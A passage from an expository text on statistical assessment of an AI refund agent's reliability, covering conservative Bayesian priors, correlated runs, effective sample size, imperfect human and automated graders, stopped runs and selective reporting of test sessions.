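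Suppose the refund operator is 60% confident that the agent fails in at most 0.1% of runs, and will say nothing more. Write a for the stated confidence, 0.6, and e for the failure probability it refers to, 0.001. The operator wants to know how confident to be, after n = 20 clean runs, that the failure probability is no higher than some bound u, say 5%. The least favorable prior follows in three steps:

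1. The operator's statement places 60% of the probability somewhere between 0 and e. Within this range, a clean session is least likely at e itself, so the session adds the least support for the claim if the whole 60% sits at e.
2. The other 40% lies somewhere above e. Any part of it between e and u would make the claim true, so the worst prior puts it all above u.
3. Above u, an agent is most likely to survive 20 runs if its failure probability is as low as possible. The 40% therefore loses the least weight if it sits just above u.

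This leaves only two possible failure probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the bound holds:

a(1 − e)ⁿ / [a(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − u)ⁿ]

In the example, the first term is 0.6 × 0.980 = 0.588 and the second is 0.4 × 0.358 = 0.143. The operator's confidence that the agent fails in at most 5% of runs therefore rises from 60% to 80%. For a bound of 1%, the second term is 0.327 and confidence rises only to 64%, because an agent that fails slightly more than 1% of the time would probably have had a clean session too.

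Zhao and colleagues used the method to recalculate Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles for self-driving cars. A manufacturer that was 90% confident, before any road tests, that its cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles. If it were 10% confident, it would need 476 million.

These savings disappear after one failure. If the refund operator records one failure in 20 runs, one of the priors consistent with the operator's statement still puts the whole 60% on an agent that never fails. The failure rules that agent out, so the operator's guaranteed confidence in the 5% bound drops to zero. Zhao and colleagues avoid this result for cars by assuming that no car can be safer than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tires and engines can always fail. Even so, after one death, a manufacturer using their method needs 3.9 billion miles to show with 95%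 confidence that a car causes at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 243 million miles under the classical calculation.

### Objections to the method

Whatever else the operator believes about the agent, their confidence in the 5% bound should be at least 80%, provided that the original statement is right and the runs are independent and representative. The method does not require anyone to believe the worst prior, which is artificial, since nobody thinks that an agent fails either in exactly 0.1% of runs or in slightly more than 5%. The prior also changes with the question, so no operator could hold the priors behind the 80% and the 64% at once. Zhao and colleagues think the usual alternative is worse, because an assessor who picks a mathematically convenient curve adds assumptions that they cannot justify, and after a session without failures the conclusion may depend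 on those assumptions.

A more practical complaint is that, because the refund operator said nothing about failure probabilities below 0.1%, even a million clean runs would not support a bound below that figure under this method. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues concede that a real expert might find this too conservative. They suggest that the expert could add a second statement about a much lower failure probability, or give some probability to the system being perfect. They consider the second statement difficult because people estimate very small probabilities poorly. As for the other option, there is little reason to think a refund agent is perfect.

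Different quantities also have different worst-case priors. After the 20 clean runs, the prior least favorable to the 1% bound gives a mean failure probability of 0.42%, but other priors consistent with the same statement give a mean as high as 1.07%. An operator who treated 0.42% as a cautious estimate would be far too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues warn against this mistake and recommend finding the worst prior separately for each quantity.

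The most serious difficulty is the stated confidence itself. The method protects the operator from assumptions they didn't mean to make, but not from overconfidence in the one they did. The following results all use e = 0.1%:

| Prior confidence that the agent fails in at most 0.1% of runs | Confidence in a 5% bound after 20 clean runs | Confidence in a 1% bound after 20 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence in a 1% bound |
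|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 12% | 569 |
| 60% | 80% | 64% | 281 |
| 90% | 96% | 92% | 83 |

Zhao, Robu and colleagues, who developed the method, wrote in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that it is an unsolved problem how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars. They defend the method by arguing that a single figure is easier to justify than a whole curve. A single figure is also easier to challenge, because a critic can ask where the 60% came from.

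Zhao, Salako and colleagues would derive the initial figure from similar past systems that passed similar checks, using the fraction that turned out to be as good as their developers hoped. For the refund agent, this raises the reference class problem again, and there is also little data. To show with 95% confidence that even one earlier agent failed in at most 0.1% of its runs, somebody would have had to check about 3,000 of those runs and find no failures.

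## Why 20 runs can count as fewer

The calculations so far treat every clean run as a separate piece of evidence. An operator who gives the agent the same four refund requests five times each may log 20 clean runs, but has seen the agent handle only four different requests. The better the result of one run predicts the result of another, the less evidence the additional runs provide.

### What links the runs

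The most obvious link between runs is a repeated request. An agent that has just refunded a broken kettle correctly will probably handle the same request correctly again, so the operator learns little from the second run. A similar request is more informative than a repeat, but still less informative than an unrelated one.

Runs are also related because they use the same instructions and tools. Suppose the shop's instructions don't say whether a refund includes the delivery charge. The agent has to guess whenever a customer paid for delivery, and if it always guesses the same way, ten such refunds test only one guess. An agent that misreads dates in the American format will make mistakes on orders from every supplier that uses it. If none of the 20 requests involves such a supplier, all 20 runs will miss this weakness.

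Memory can link the results of otherwise unrelated requests. If the agent keeps notes, a wrong note from run 3 may spoil the next 17 runs, and a helpful one may help the agent succeed in them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how a failure in conventional software can similarly corrupt a program's internal state and make the next failure more likely. Difficult conditions also tend to occur together, as when a self-driving car drives into bad weather. Easy conditions do too, and they produce long series of clean runs.

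A feature that all the runs share doesn't make them less informative if the agent's later work shares it too. For example, 20 test runs that all involve kettle refunds are a fair sample if the shop sells only kettles.

### Tasks and repeats

Two Microsoft researchers, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of chance in a test. The operator happens to pick some tasks and not others, and the agent happens to do well or badly on each attempt. Let r be the agent's probability of success on a particular task, and let t² be the variance of r from task to task. If the operator draws M tasks at random from the agent's future work and runs each one N times, the variance of the average success rate is

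[t² + E(r(1 − r)) / N] / M

Here r(1 − r) is the variance of a single attempt at one task, and E is the average over tasks. Repeating tasks shrinks only the second term in the brackets, while adding tasks shrinks the whole expression.

Suppose the agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 20%. Its average success rate is 0.9. The variance between tasks is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, and the average of r(1 − r) is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. For four tasks run five times each, the formula gives a variance of (0.04 + 0.05 / 5) / 4 = 0.0125.

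With n independent runs and a 90% success rate, the variance would be 0.09 / n, which equals 0.0125 when n is 7.2. The session's effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information, is therefore about 7. Other ways of spending 20 runs on the same agent give very different results:

| Session | Variance of the average | Effective sample size | Chance that all 20 runs are clean |
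|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, once each | 0.0045 | 20 | 12% |
| 10 tasks, twice each | 0.0065 | 14 | 20% |
| 4 tasks, 5 times each | 0.0125 | 7 | 42% |
| 1 task, 20 times | 0.0425 | 2 | 80% |

Even if the operator repeated the four tasks forever, the effective sample size would never exceed 9. With enough repeats, the operator would learn exactly how well the agent handles those four tasks, but would still be uncertain about all the others.

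The last column gives the probability that this agent, which fails in 10% of its runs, produces a clean session. With four tasks run five times each, that probability is 42%. In 97% of those clean sessions, the operator drew none of the difficult requests.

Larger tests have the same problem. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 different tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct calculation gave 7.3. The 400 runs therefore carried about as much information as 46 independent ones.

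In the extreme case, the agent either always succeeds on a task or always fails on it. Repeating a task then adds no information, so 20 clean runs on four tasks count as only four observations. An operator who starts from the uniform prior would estimate a mean failure probability of 1 in 6 instead of 1 in 22, and the 95% upper bound would rise from 13% to about 45%.

### Clean sessions and effective sample size

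The effective sample size comes from the variance of an average, so it is only an approximation for a session with no failures, where the probability of having no failures matters instead. The agent in the example has a 42% chance of completing four tasks five times each without a failure, about the same as the chance of no failures in 8 independent runs at a 90% success rate.

Another agent could have the same average and the same variance between tasks but a different pattern of failures. Suppose it always fails on 4.7% of tasks and fails in 5.6% of runs on the rest. Its chance of a clean session on four tasks run five times each is only 26%, so a clean session would be about as strong evidence that the operator doesn't have this agent as 13 clean independent runs. The formula gives 7 for both agents.

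The operator also can't estimate the variance between tasks from a clean session. Every task has an observed success rate of 100%, so the estimated variance is zero, and repeats would wrongly appear to be as good as new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give a similar warning that if every attempt at a single task succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, but the true success probability may still be below 1. The operator has to get t² from another source, such as earlier tests that included failures. Otherwise, the operator can quote both the 13% and the 45%, the results for fully independent and fully dependent repeats.

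### Tasks that fail repeatedly

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on all requests or every time on a few. For example, two agents could both succeed in 90% of runs, but one has a 10% chance of failing on any request, while the other always fails on the same tenth of requests and never on the rest.

The two agents differ in pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For k = 20, it is 12% for the agent that fails at random and 90% for the agent that always fails on the same requests. Despite the second agent's higher score, its customers with those requests will get the wrong answer however often they ask, while a customer of the first agent would usually get the right answer on a second attempt. But if the operator can work out what the requests that always fail have in common, a human can take them over.

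Testers estimate pass^k for one task by taking every possible group of k recorded attempts and calculating the share of groups in which all k succeeded. If 18 of 20 attempts succeeded, the estimate for k = 5 is 55%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the fifth power gives 59%, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average because it can count the same success more than once. For a set of tasks, testers have to estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because using the overall success rate would assume that all tasks are equally hard.

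They also analyzed how Qwen3.8-27B performed on Li and colleagues' business tasks before and after additional training. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with 69 of the 104 tasks improving and 28 getting worse. Only 46 of these 97 changes were too large to attribute to chance at the usual 95% level. In the retail tasks, the average rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, but both versions failed every attempt at 10 of the 98 tasks, which a shop could not tell from the averages alone.

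### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured how often repeated attempts by the same agent end the same way. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted each task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web searches and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*.

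For each task, they calculated

(2 × share of successful attempts − 1)²

and averaged the results over tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four of one and one of the other score 0.36, and a split of three to two scores 0.04. The score thus rewards an agent for failing consistently as much as for succeeding consistently. It is also somewhat generous when there are few repeats. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would average 0.2 over five attempts, although its results are as unpredictable as possible.

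Consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run, but the order varied. They were generally more consistent on the customer-service tasks, where they had fewer possible actions, than on GAIA.

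An agent's inconsistency is bad for customers, but it makes repeated runs of the same task more useful to the operator, because success on one run doesn't guarantee success on the next. If the agent's results were perfectly consistent, the operator would learn nothing by repeating the task.

Changing the wording of a request can make a repeat more informative. Rabanser and colleagues also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, with the kinds of abbreviations and typing errors real users make. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreadings do less harm on the customer-service tasks because only a few sequences of actions are valid.

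Repeating a test can't correct errors in it. Other researchers had found mistakes, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of *τ-bench*, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A wrong answer key leads to the same grading error on every attempt at the task, and an operator who misunderstands the refund policy will likewise make the same grading error in all 20 runs.

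### When more clean runs lower confidence

The formula for tasks and repeats assumes that attempts at the same task are independent once r is fixed. Milletarì and Kundu leave other forms of dependence to future work. An agent that keeps notes violates the independence assumption. The operator may also suspect that the runs depend on each other but not know how.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to include such a suspicion in the calculation. They use a model with two unknown quantities, the failure probability x and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, the runs are independent. If λ is larger, the dependence is positive, and failures and clean runs both come in clusters. If λ is smaller, the dependence is negative, and they tend to alternate. The probability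 of n clean runs is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

An agent with a 10% chance of failing on any given run has a 12% chance of 20 clean runs if the runs are independent. If the probability of failure is still 10% overall but each failure has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the chance of 20 clean runs rises to 30%. If every run has the same outcome as the first, the chance is 90%, whether there are 20 runs or a million.

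The operator from the previous section was 60% confident that the agent fails in at most 0.1% of runs. Under conservative Bayesian inference, 20 clean runs raised the operator's confidence in a 5% bound to at least 80%. Now suppose the operator also gives a 5% probability to positive dependence and none to negative dependence. The least favorable prior assigns this 5% to an agent that fails slightly more than 5% of the time and whose runs all go the same way. As before, write a for the 60%, e for 0.1% and u for the 5% bound, and let d be the probability of positive dependence. The guaranteed confidence is then

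a(1 − e)ⁿ / [a(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − a − d)(1 − u)ⁿ + d(1 − u)]

The last term, d(1 − u), does not contain n, so clean runs never reduce it.

| Clean runs | Confidence in a 5% bound, assuming independence | Confidence with a 5% probability of positive dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 77% |
| 115 | 99.8% | 92% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

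Confidence peaks at about 115 clean runs and then falls. By that point, the record has practically ruled out an agent that fails in 5% of independent runs. The record could still come from a good agent that fails in 0.1% of independent runs, or from a bad agent whose runs either all succeed or all fail. The good agent has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean runs. The bad agent has a 95% chance of completing any number of them, because every run has the same result as the first, so a long enough clean record favors the bad agent.

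Few real agents behave like this, but some testing mistakes have the same effect. All the test requests may have been easy, the program that generates them may never produce a difficult one, or the checker may miss the failures. Any of these would explain a perfect record, no matter how many runs it covers.

The result doesn't depend on the crude prior in this example. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with smooth beta priors for a nuclear protection system, where the assessor gave a 5% probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence. They prove that under such a prior, the guaranteed confidence eventually falls to zero if the assessor gives any probability to positive dependence.

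These figures are the lowest confidence compatible with what the operator said beforehand. Other priors that fit the same statements would give much higher confidence, so an operator doesn't have to believe the agent is bad after 10,000 clean runs. But the fall in confidence shows that more clean runs of the same kind cannot settle whether the agent is reliable. The operator first needs evidence against the pessimistic explanations, such as evidence that the checker catches errors and that the test included difficult requests.

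### When the independence assumption does no harm

Assuming that runs are independent makes little difference when the session is short and the assessor has only a small doubt about the assumption. In the refund example, a 5% probability of positive dependence lowers the confidence after 20 clean runs from 80% to 77%. An assessor who had strong evidence for the system before testing can also rely on the assumption for longer sessions.

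Negative dependence hardly matters if there are no failures. It could arise if a tester deliberately mixed hard requests with easy ones, so that failures and clean runs alternated. A long clean record is evidence against such a pattern, and Salako and Zhao found that the probability an assessor gives to negative dependence has no visible effect on the result.

Another exception is a system that may have no faults, because a fault-free system would never fail a run. As clean runs accumulate, confidence then levels off instead of falling. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 70% confident that a simple nuclear protection system has no faults. If an operator were equally confident in the small program that blocks refunds above 50 euros, and assigned a 5% probability to positive dependence, confidence in a 5% bound would approach 94%. This doesn't help with the language model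 itself, because it is implausible that the model has no faults.

A failure among clean runs can help, because it rules out the most pessimistic explanation, that all the runs had to go the same way. Enough clean runs after it can then bring confidence close to certainty, which an unbroken record could not do. Salako and Zhao show this for self-driving cars, assuming that no car is perfect. Each failure also greatly increases the amount of driving required, and consecutive failures increase it further. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor's initial confidence in the system is no greater than the probability they gave to positive dependence between runs, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however many clean runs follow.

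Even a small doubt about independence can greatly weaken what a very long test shows. In another of their examples, a system that cannot be fault-free passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor assumes the results are independent, they can be 99% confident that the system fails less than once in about 21,000 uses. If they allow a 0.35% probability that the results are positively dependent, they can be 99% confident only that it fails less than once in 10 uses.

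In a short session, doubt about whether the runs are independent has to be large to have a comparable effect, but it may well be if the operator has repeated the same few requests. Suppose the refund operator starts out 60% confident in the 5% bound and assigns the entire remaining 40% to positive dependence between runs. The 20 clean runs then raise that confidence only to 61%.

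## How the record of a session can mislead

So far the calculations have taken the session's log at face value. But somebody has to notice each failure, decide when to step in, write down what went wrong and choose when to stop, and any of these can make the log look better than the agent. (Whether the agent itself behaves differently under observation is a separate matter.)

### Failures that people miss

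Some clean runs may be failures that nobody noticed. Suppose the operator notices a share d of all failures. If the agent fails with probability p, a run then looks clean with probability

1 − dp

When the failure rate p is small, 20 clean runs checked by a method that catches a fraction d of failures carry about as much information as 20 × d runs checked perfectly. With a uniform prior and d = 0.5, the mean failure probability after 20 clean runs is 9.1%, compared with 4.5% with perfect checking, and the 95% upper bound rises from 13% to about 27%. The likelihood ratio favoring a 1% failure rate over a 10% one falls from 6.7 to 2.5.

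An operator who has no idea what d is, and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, can conclude much less. After 20 clean runs, the mean failure probability is 26% and the upper bound is 83%, because the operator may be missing almost every failure. After 200 clean runs, the mean would still be 17%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. To test how well people evaluate an agent's work, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

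Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results and recognized four more that they didn't manage to fix, so they noticed about 45%. For an operator who did no better, 20 clean runs would put an upper bound of about 29% on the agent's failure rate.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to look for errors than run the required checks, but in 23 cases they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed this error, because the balance should then be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not have.

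The share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the one with refunds, so an average d can hide a kind of failure that the operator almost never notices. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they left unfixed. The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects, so none of these rates applies directly to refunds.

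Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found something similar with an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged finished answers, half of them wrong, and could use a browser to check. The accuracy figures imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers when they saw the agent's ordinary list of steps. They also accepted 11 with a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and this display made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. In an earlier round, people who had accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The samples are small, but participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, as in the programming study.

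### Failures that automated graders miss

An operator with hundreds of runs to check will probably use a program to grade them, often another language model. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared such graders with human judgments of web tasks. Two earlier graders accepted many failed runs as successes: WebVoyager accepted at least 45% of them and WebJudge at least 22%. The researchers' own grader accepted between 1% and 8%, though the study includes no independent confirmation of this figure.

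How well a grading program catches faults also depends on the kind of fault. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a grader that was given only the outcome caught 34% of the runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool and 74% of those in which it had skipped a required precondition. It also wrongly flagged 33% of the faultless runs. A grader that read every step caught both kinds of fault every time and flagged no faultless runs. A smaller model that also read every step caught all the faults too, but it flagged every faultless run, so its verdicts did not separate faulty runs from faultless ones. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found graders accepting failed runs of mobile phone tasks because the final screen looked right, the agent had done part of the task, or the grader had overlooked a condition such as "cheapest".

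If the refund operator's checks were as good as each of these, 20 clean runs would support the following bounds:

| Checker | Share of failures noticed | 95% upper bound after 20 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect checker | 100% | 13% |
| Rosset and colleagues' own grader | at least 92% | at most 14% |
| WebJudge | at most 78% | at least 17% |
| WebVoyager | at most 55% | at least 24% |
| People looking for silent code defects | about 45% | about 29% |
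| Outcome-only grader, wrong tool used | 34% | 39% |

In a live system the share can be lower still. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate recorded no failures. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations.

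The language model that graded the conversations had flagged many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, mostly about order confirmations. But the gate did not use these notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so its results showed all 220 conversations as passing.

A zero of this kind is also hard to correct. If a checker raises no false alarms, the usual correction divides the recorded failure rate by d, but zero divided by d is still zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that no such correction can recover the true rate when the checker records no failures. An operator who knows that d is well above zero can still calculate an upper bound, as in the table, but if d is zero, a clean session of any length provides no information about the failure rate.

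Adding more automated checks does not necessarily help. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 further checks, all of which passed during most of its silent failures. A person using the product found more of those failures than any other method did. The study covers cases selected because the tests had missed them, so it can't show what share of failures the tests miss in general.

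Sometimes the checker's definition of success is too narrow. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. Not every rejection means the code failed, since maintainers may turn down working code. But an operator who tests only whether the refund amount is correct may likewise get a clean record from an agent the shop would not want.

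### Runs that the operator stops

Suppose the operator sees the agent preparing to pay 400 euros on a 40-euro order and stops it. The agent might have noticed the extra zero before paying, or it might not have. If the operator stops three of the 20 runs in this way and the other 17 are clean, the conclusion depends heavily on how the three are counted:

| Treatment of the three stopped runs | Mean failure probability | 95% upper bound |
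|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 4.5% | 13% |
| Drop them | 5.3% | 15% |
| Count them as failures | 18% | 33% |

Counting runs that the operator stopped as successes gives the agent credit for the operator's work. That is defensible if a person will keep approving every payment just as attentively, because the shop then needs to know the combined failure rate of the agent and the person. It is wrong if the agent will work alone. Dropping the stopped runs probably makes the agent look more reliable than it is, because the operator stopped them when something seemed wrong, and they were therefore more likely than the others to end in failure. Counting them all as failures is cautious, but too harsh if the agent would have corrected itself.

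Engineers who test self-driving vehicles have the same problem when a driver or a safety system intervenes. As Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out, a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake. Reviewers therefore try to work out what would have happened otherwise, which is known as counterfactual review:

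1. They take the recorded state of the vehicle and its surroundings up to the intervention.
2. They simulate what the vehicle would have done without the intervention, and sometimes how other road users would have reacted.
3. They apply a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a failure.

Schwall and colleagues, whose work Salako and Muhammad cite, used data from public roads to simulate what would have happened if the human driver had not taken over. The result depends on the simulation, especially on how it models other people, and may not be definitive.

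A refund agent is easier to review than a car because the operator can restore a copy of the shop's records from the moment of the stop and let the agent finish there, with a simulated customer and no real money. The agent's behavior varies, so the operator needs to continue each stopped run several times. Suppose the operator continues each of the three runs ten times, and they end in failure nine times, five times and never. The expected number of failures is then 0.9 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.4, and the mean failure probability is roughly 11%.

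Replaying a recorded run does not always reproduce it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), replay reproduced 70 of 94 recorded agent runs, and the others contained output that changed each time. Reading the log instead is not always reliable either. In the same study, a person and a language model reviewed 30 failed runs, and one found no mistake in 11 of them while the other found none in 7.

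### What disengagement counts show

A disengagement occurs when control of a self-driving vehicle passes to the human driver because of a failure. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the disengagement count as an indicator of safety. The number per mile is a tempting measure because disengagements are much more common than crashes and the number tends to fall as testing goes on. Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's counts to forecast later ones, and they consider such forecasts useful for planning tests.

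The count depends on the driver as well as the vehicle. As the software improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and watch the traffic less closely, which makes them worse at taking over when needed. The vehicle's backup systems may also cope less well with the new mix of situations the improved software gets into. A company that wants a low count can also reduce it without making the vehicle safer.

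The refund operator's interventions are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the agent does something that deserves a stop in 10 of every 100 runs, and the operator intervenes in nine of those ten at first but later grows careless and intervenes in only three. A fall in interventions therefore doesn't show that the agent has improved.

Attention may fade quickly after a visible failure. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

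### Logs that omit the type of failure

Even when the operator catches every failure and stops no runs, the log may record only that a run failed, not how. Salako and Muhammad examined what an assessor loses without that detail.

They modeled a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which repeatedly decides whether to allow the car's planned movement or intervene. The monitor can intervene needlessly, with unknown probability P, or allow something dangerous, with unknown probability Q. If a detailed log of n decisions shows j needless interventions and k dangerous permissions, the probability of that record is proportional to

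Pʲ × Qᵏ × (1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻ʲ⁻ᵏ

If the log gives only the total number of failures, f, the assessor has to use

(P + Q)ᶠ × (1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻ᶠ

Salako and Muhammad then applied conservative Bayesian inference. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails in no more than about 1 in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a looser bound. As long as there are no failures, the assessor needs the same number of decisions with the detailed log as with the coarse one.

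Suppose an assessor has reached 95% confidence by the time the first failure occurs, after about 900 billion decisions. With the coarse log, about 10 billion further decisions without a failure would restore that confidence. With the detailed log, it would take about 10 trillion if the assessor can rule out a monitor that never makes one of the two kinds of error, and otherwise no number would be enough.

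For example, suppose the operator who was 60% confident that the refund agent fails in at most 0.1% of runs also assumes that every agent has a failure rate of at least 1 in 100,000 runs. The refund agent can fail by paying wrongly or by refusing wrongly. In 300 runs it fails once, with a wrong payment.

| What the operator uses | Guaranteed confidence that the agent fails in at most 5% of runs |
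|---|---|
| One failure, type unknown | 99.9% |
| One wrong payment | 0% |
| One wrong payment, and an assumption that each type occurs at least once in 200,000 runs | 99.8% |

The operator's statement about the total failure rate allows for a good agent that sometimes refuses wrongly but never pays wrongly. The least favorable prior puts the whole 60% on that agent. A wrong payment rules it out, leaving only bad agents and a guaranteed confidence of zero. If the log records only "failure", the failure could have been a wrong refusal, so the good agent remains possible.

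An operator who can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure recovers almost all the lost confidence. But the 99.9% is less conservative than it appears. Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees the lowest confidence only for the data and model the assessor supplies, and the coarse log omits how the failures divide into types, which could have lowered the result. To keep the guarantee with a coarse log, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible division and reporting the lowest.

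They assume that the assessor classifies each decision correctly, and they do not model wrong or doubtful labels. Leaving failure types out of the log does no harm until the first failure, after which a few words about what went wrong can change the conclusion.

### Choosing which session to show

Suppose a developer shows the shop a recording of 20 clean runs. An agent that fails in 10% of runs has only a 12% chance of a clean session, so the recording looks like good evidence against such an agent. But if the developer recorded ten sessions and picked the best, the chance that at least one was clean is

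1 − (1 − 0.12)¹⁰

or about 73%. For an agent that fails in 1% of runs, it is almost 100%. The likelihood ratio in favor of the better agent is therefore about 1.4 instead of 6.7, and an operator who started at 50% should move only to 58%. If the developer could have gone on recording until a clean session turned up, the ratio would be 1 and the recording would show nothing about the failure rate.

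Looking at all ten sessions corrects this. If the 200 runs contain 20 failures, the uniform prior gives a mean failure probability of 10.4%, regardless of which session the developer prefers.

Operators can bias the record by choosing which sessions to keep, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. If the agent fails in the third run of a session, the operator may blame a badly prepared test account, start a new session and keep only the record of the new one. The account may have been at fault, but the operator would probably not have inspected it so closely after a successful run. The same rules for discarding a run therefore have to apply to runs that went well.

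If an operator tests ten different agents once each and only one has a clean session, that agent's 20 runs count in full because it has no hidden runs. But the other nine agents' failures should also inform the operator's prior. If all ten come from the same developer and nine did badly, the operator has reason to think the tenth was lucky.

### Stopping when satisfied

An operator might also stop watching once the results look good enough. If the operator reports every run, stopping this way does not change the Bayesian posterior.

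Two operators might each log 29 clean runs followed by one failure, one having planned to watch 30 runs and the other to stop at the first failure. If p is the probability that a run fails, the probability of this record is p × (1 − p)²⁹ under either plan. The decision to stop depended only on the plan and the runs already in the log, so it adds no information about p. With the uniform prior, both operators get a mean of 6.3% for p and an upper bound of 14.4%.

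Classical statisticians give the two operators different upper bounds on the agent's failure rate, because the bound depends on how likely a session of the same design was to turn out this well or better. For the operator who planned 30 runs, "this well or better" means one failure or none in 30, and the bound is 14.9%. For the operator who waited for a failure, it means a first failure on run 30 or later, and the bound is 9.8%. To a Bayesian, it seems odd that the operator's unspoken plans should affect what the same 30 runs show about the agent.

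The classical objection is that an operator who may stop at any time can keep testing until the result looks good. Suppose an agent fails in exactly 10% of runs, and the operator will approve it once the classical bound on its failure rate falls below 10%. If the length of the session is fixed in advance, the chance of wrongly approving the agent is at most 5%. If the operator instead recalculates the bound after every run and stops as soon as it is low enough, the chance reaches 10% within the first 76 runs and keeps rising the longer the operator is willing to test.

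Bayesians reply that their guarantee holds on average over the agents the operator's prior allows for, not for each fixed failure rate. If failure rates are distributed as the prior describes, then of the agents to which the operator gives a 95% probability of meeting some limit, 95% will meet it, whenever the operator stops. This reply is sound if the prior is well supported. It is weaker for a short session with few failures, where the result depends heavily on the prior and fixing the session's length in advance gives some protection against a bad prior.

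Both sides need the complete log. An operator who watches until an agent has 20 clean runs in a row, and reports only those 20, will eventually approve any agent that sometimes succeeds. An agent that fails in 10% of runs would reach 20 in a row after about 72 runs on average. The full log would also contain about seven failures, and the operator's posterior would reflect them.

The log also needs to record why the operator ended the session. If the operator stops after 15 clean runs because the developer has phoned to warn of a bug in the payment tool, the record of those runs is accurate, but it leaves out the evidence from the phone call.

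## Which evidence carries over to a wider scope

Even a complete and accurate log covers only the runs that took place. The operator wants to draw conclusions about other runs, often with harder requests, wider permissions or longer tasks.

A failure probability holds only for a stated scope. This is also true of conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

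### The mix of requests

A scope's operational profile is how often each kind of task occurs in actual use. If the first kind makes up a share w₁ of the requests and the agent fails on it with probability p₁, and so on for the other kinds, the failure probability for the whole scope is

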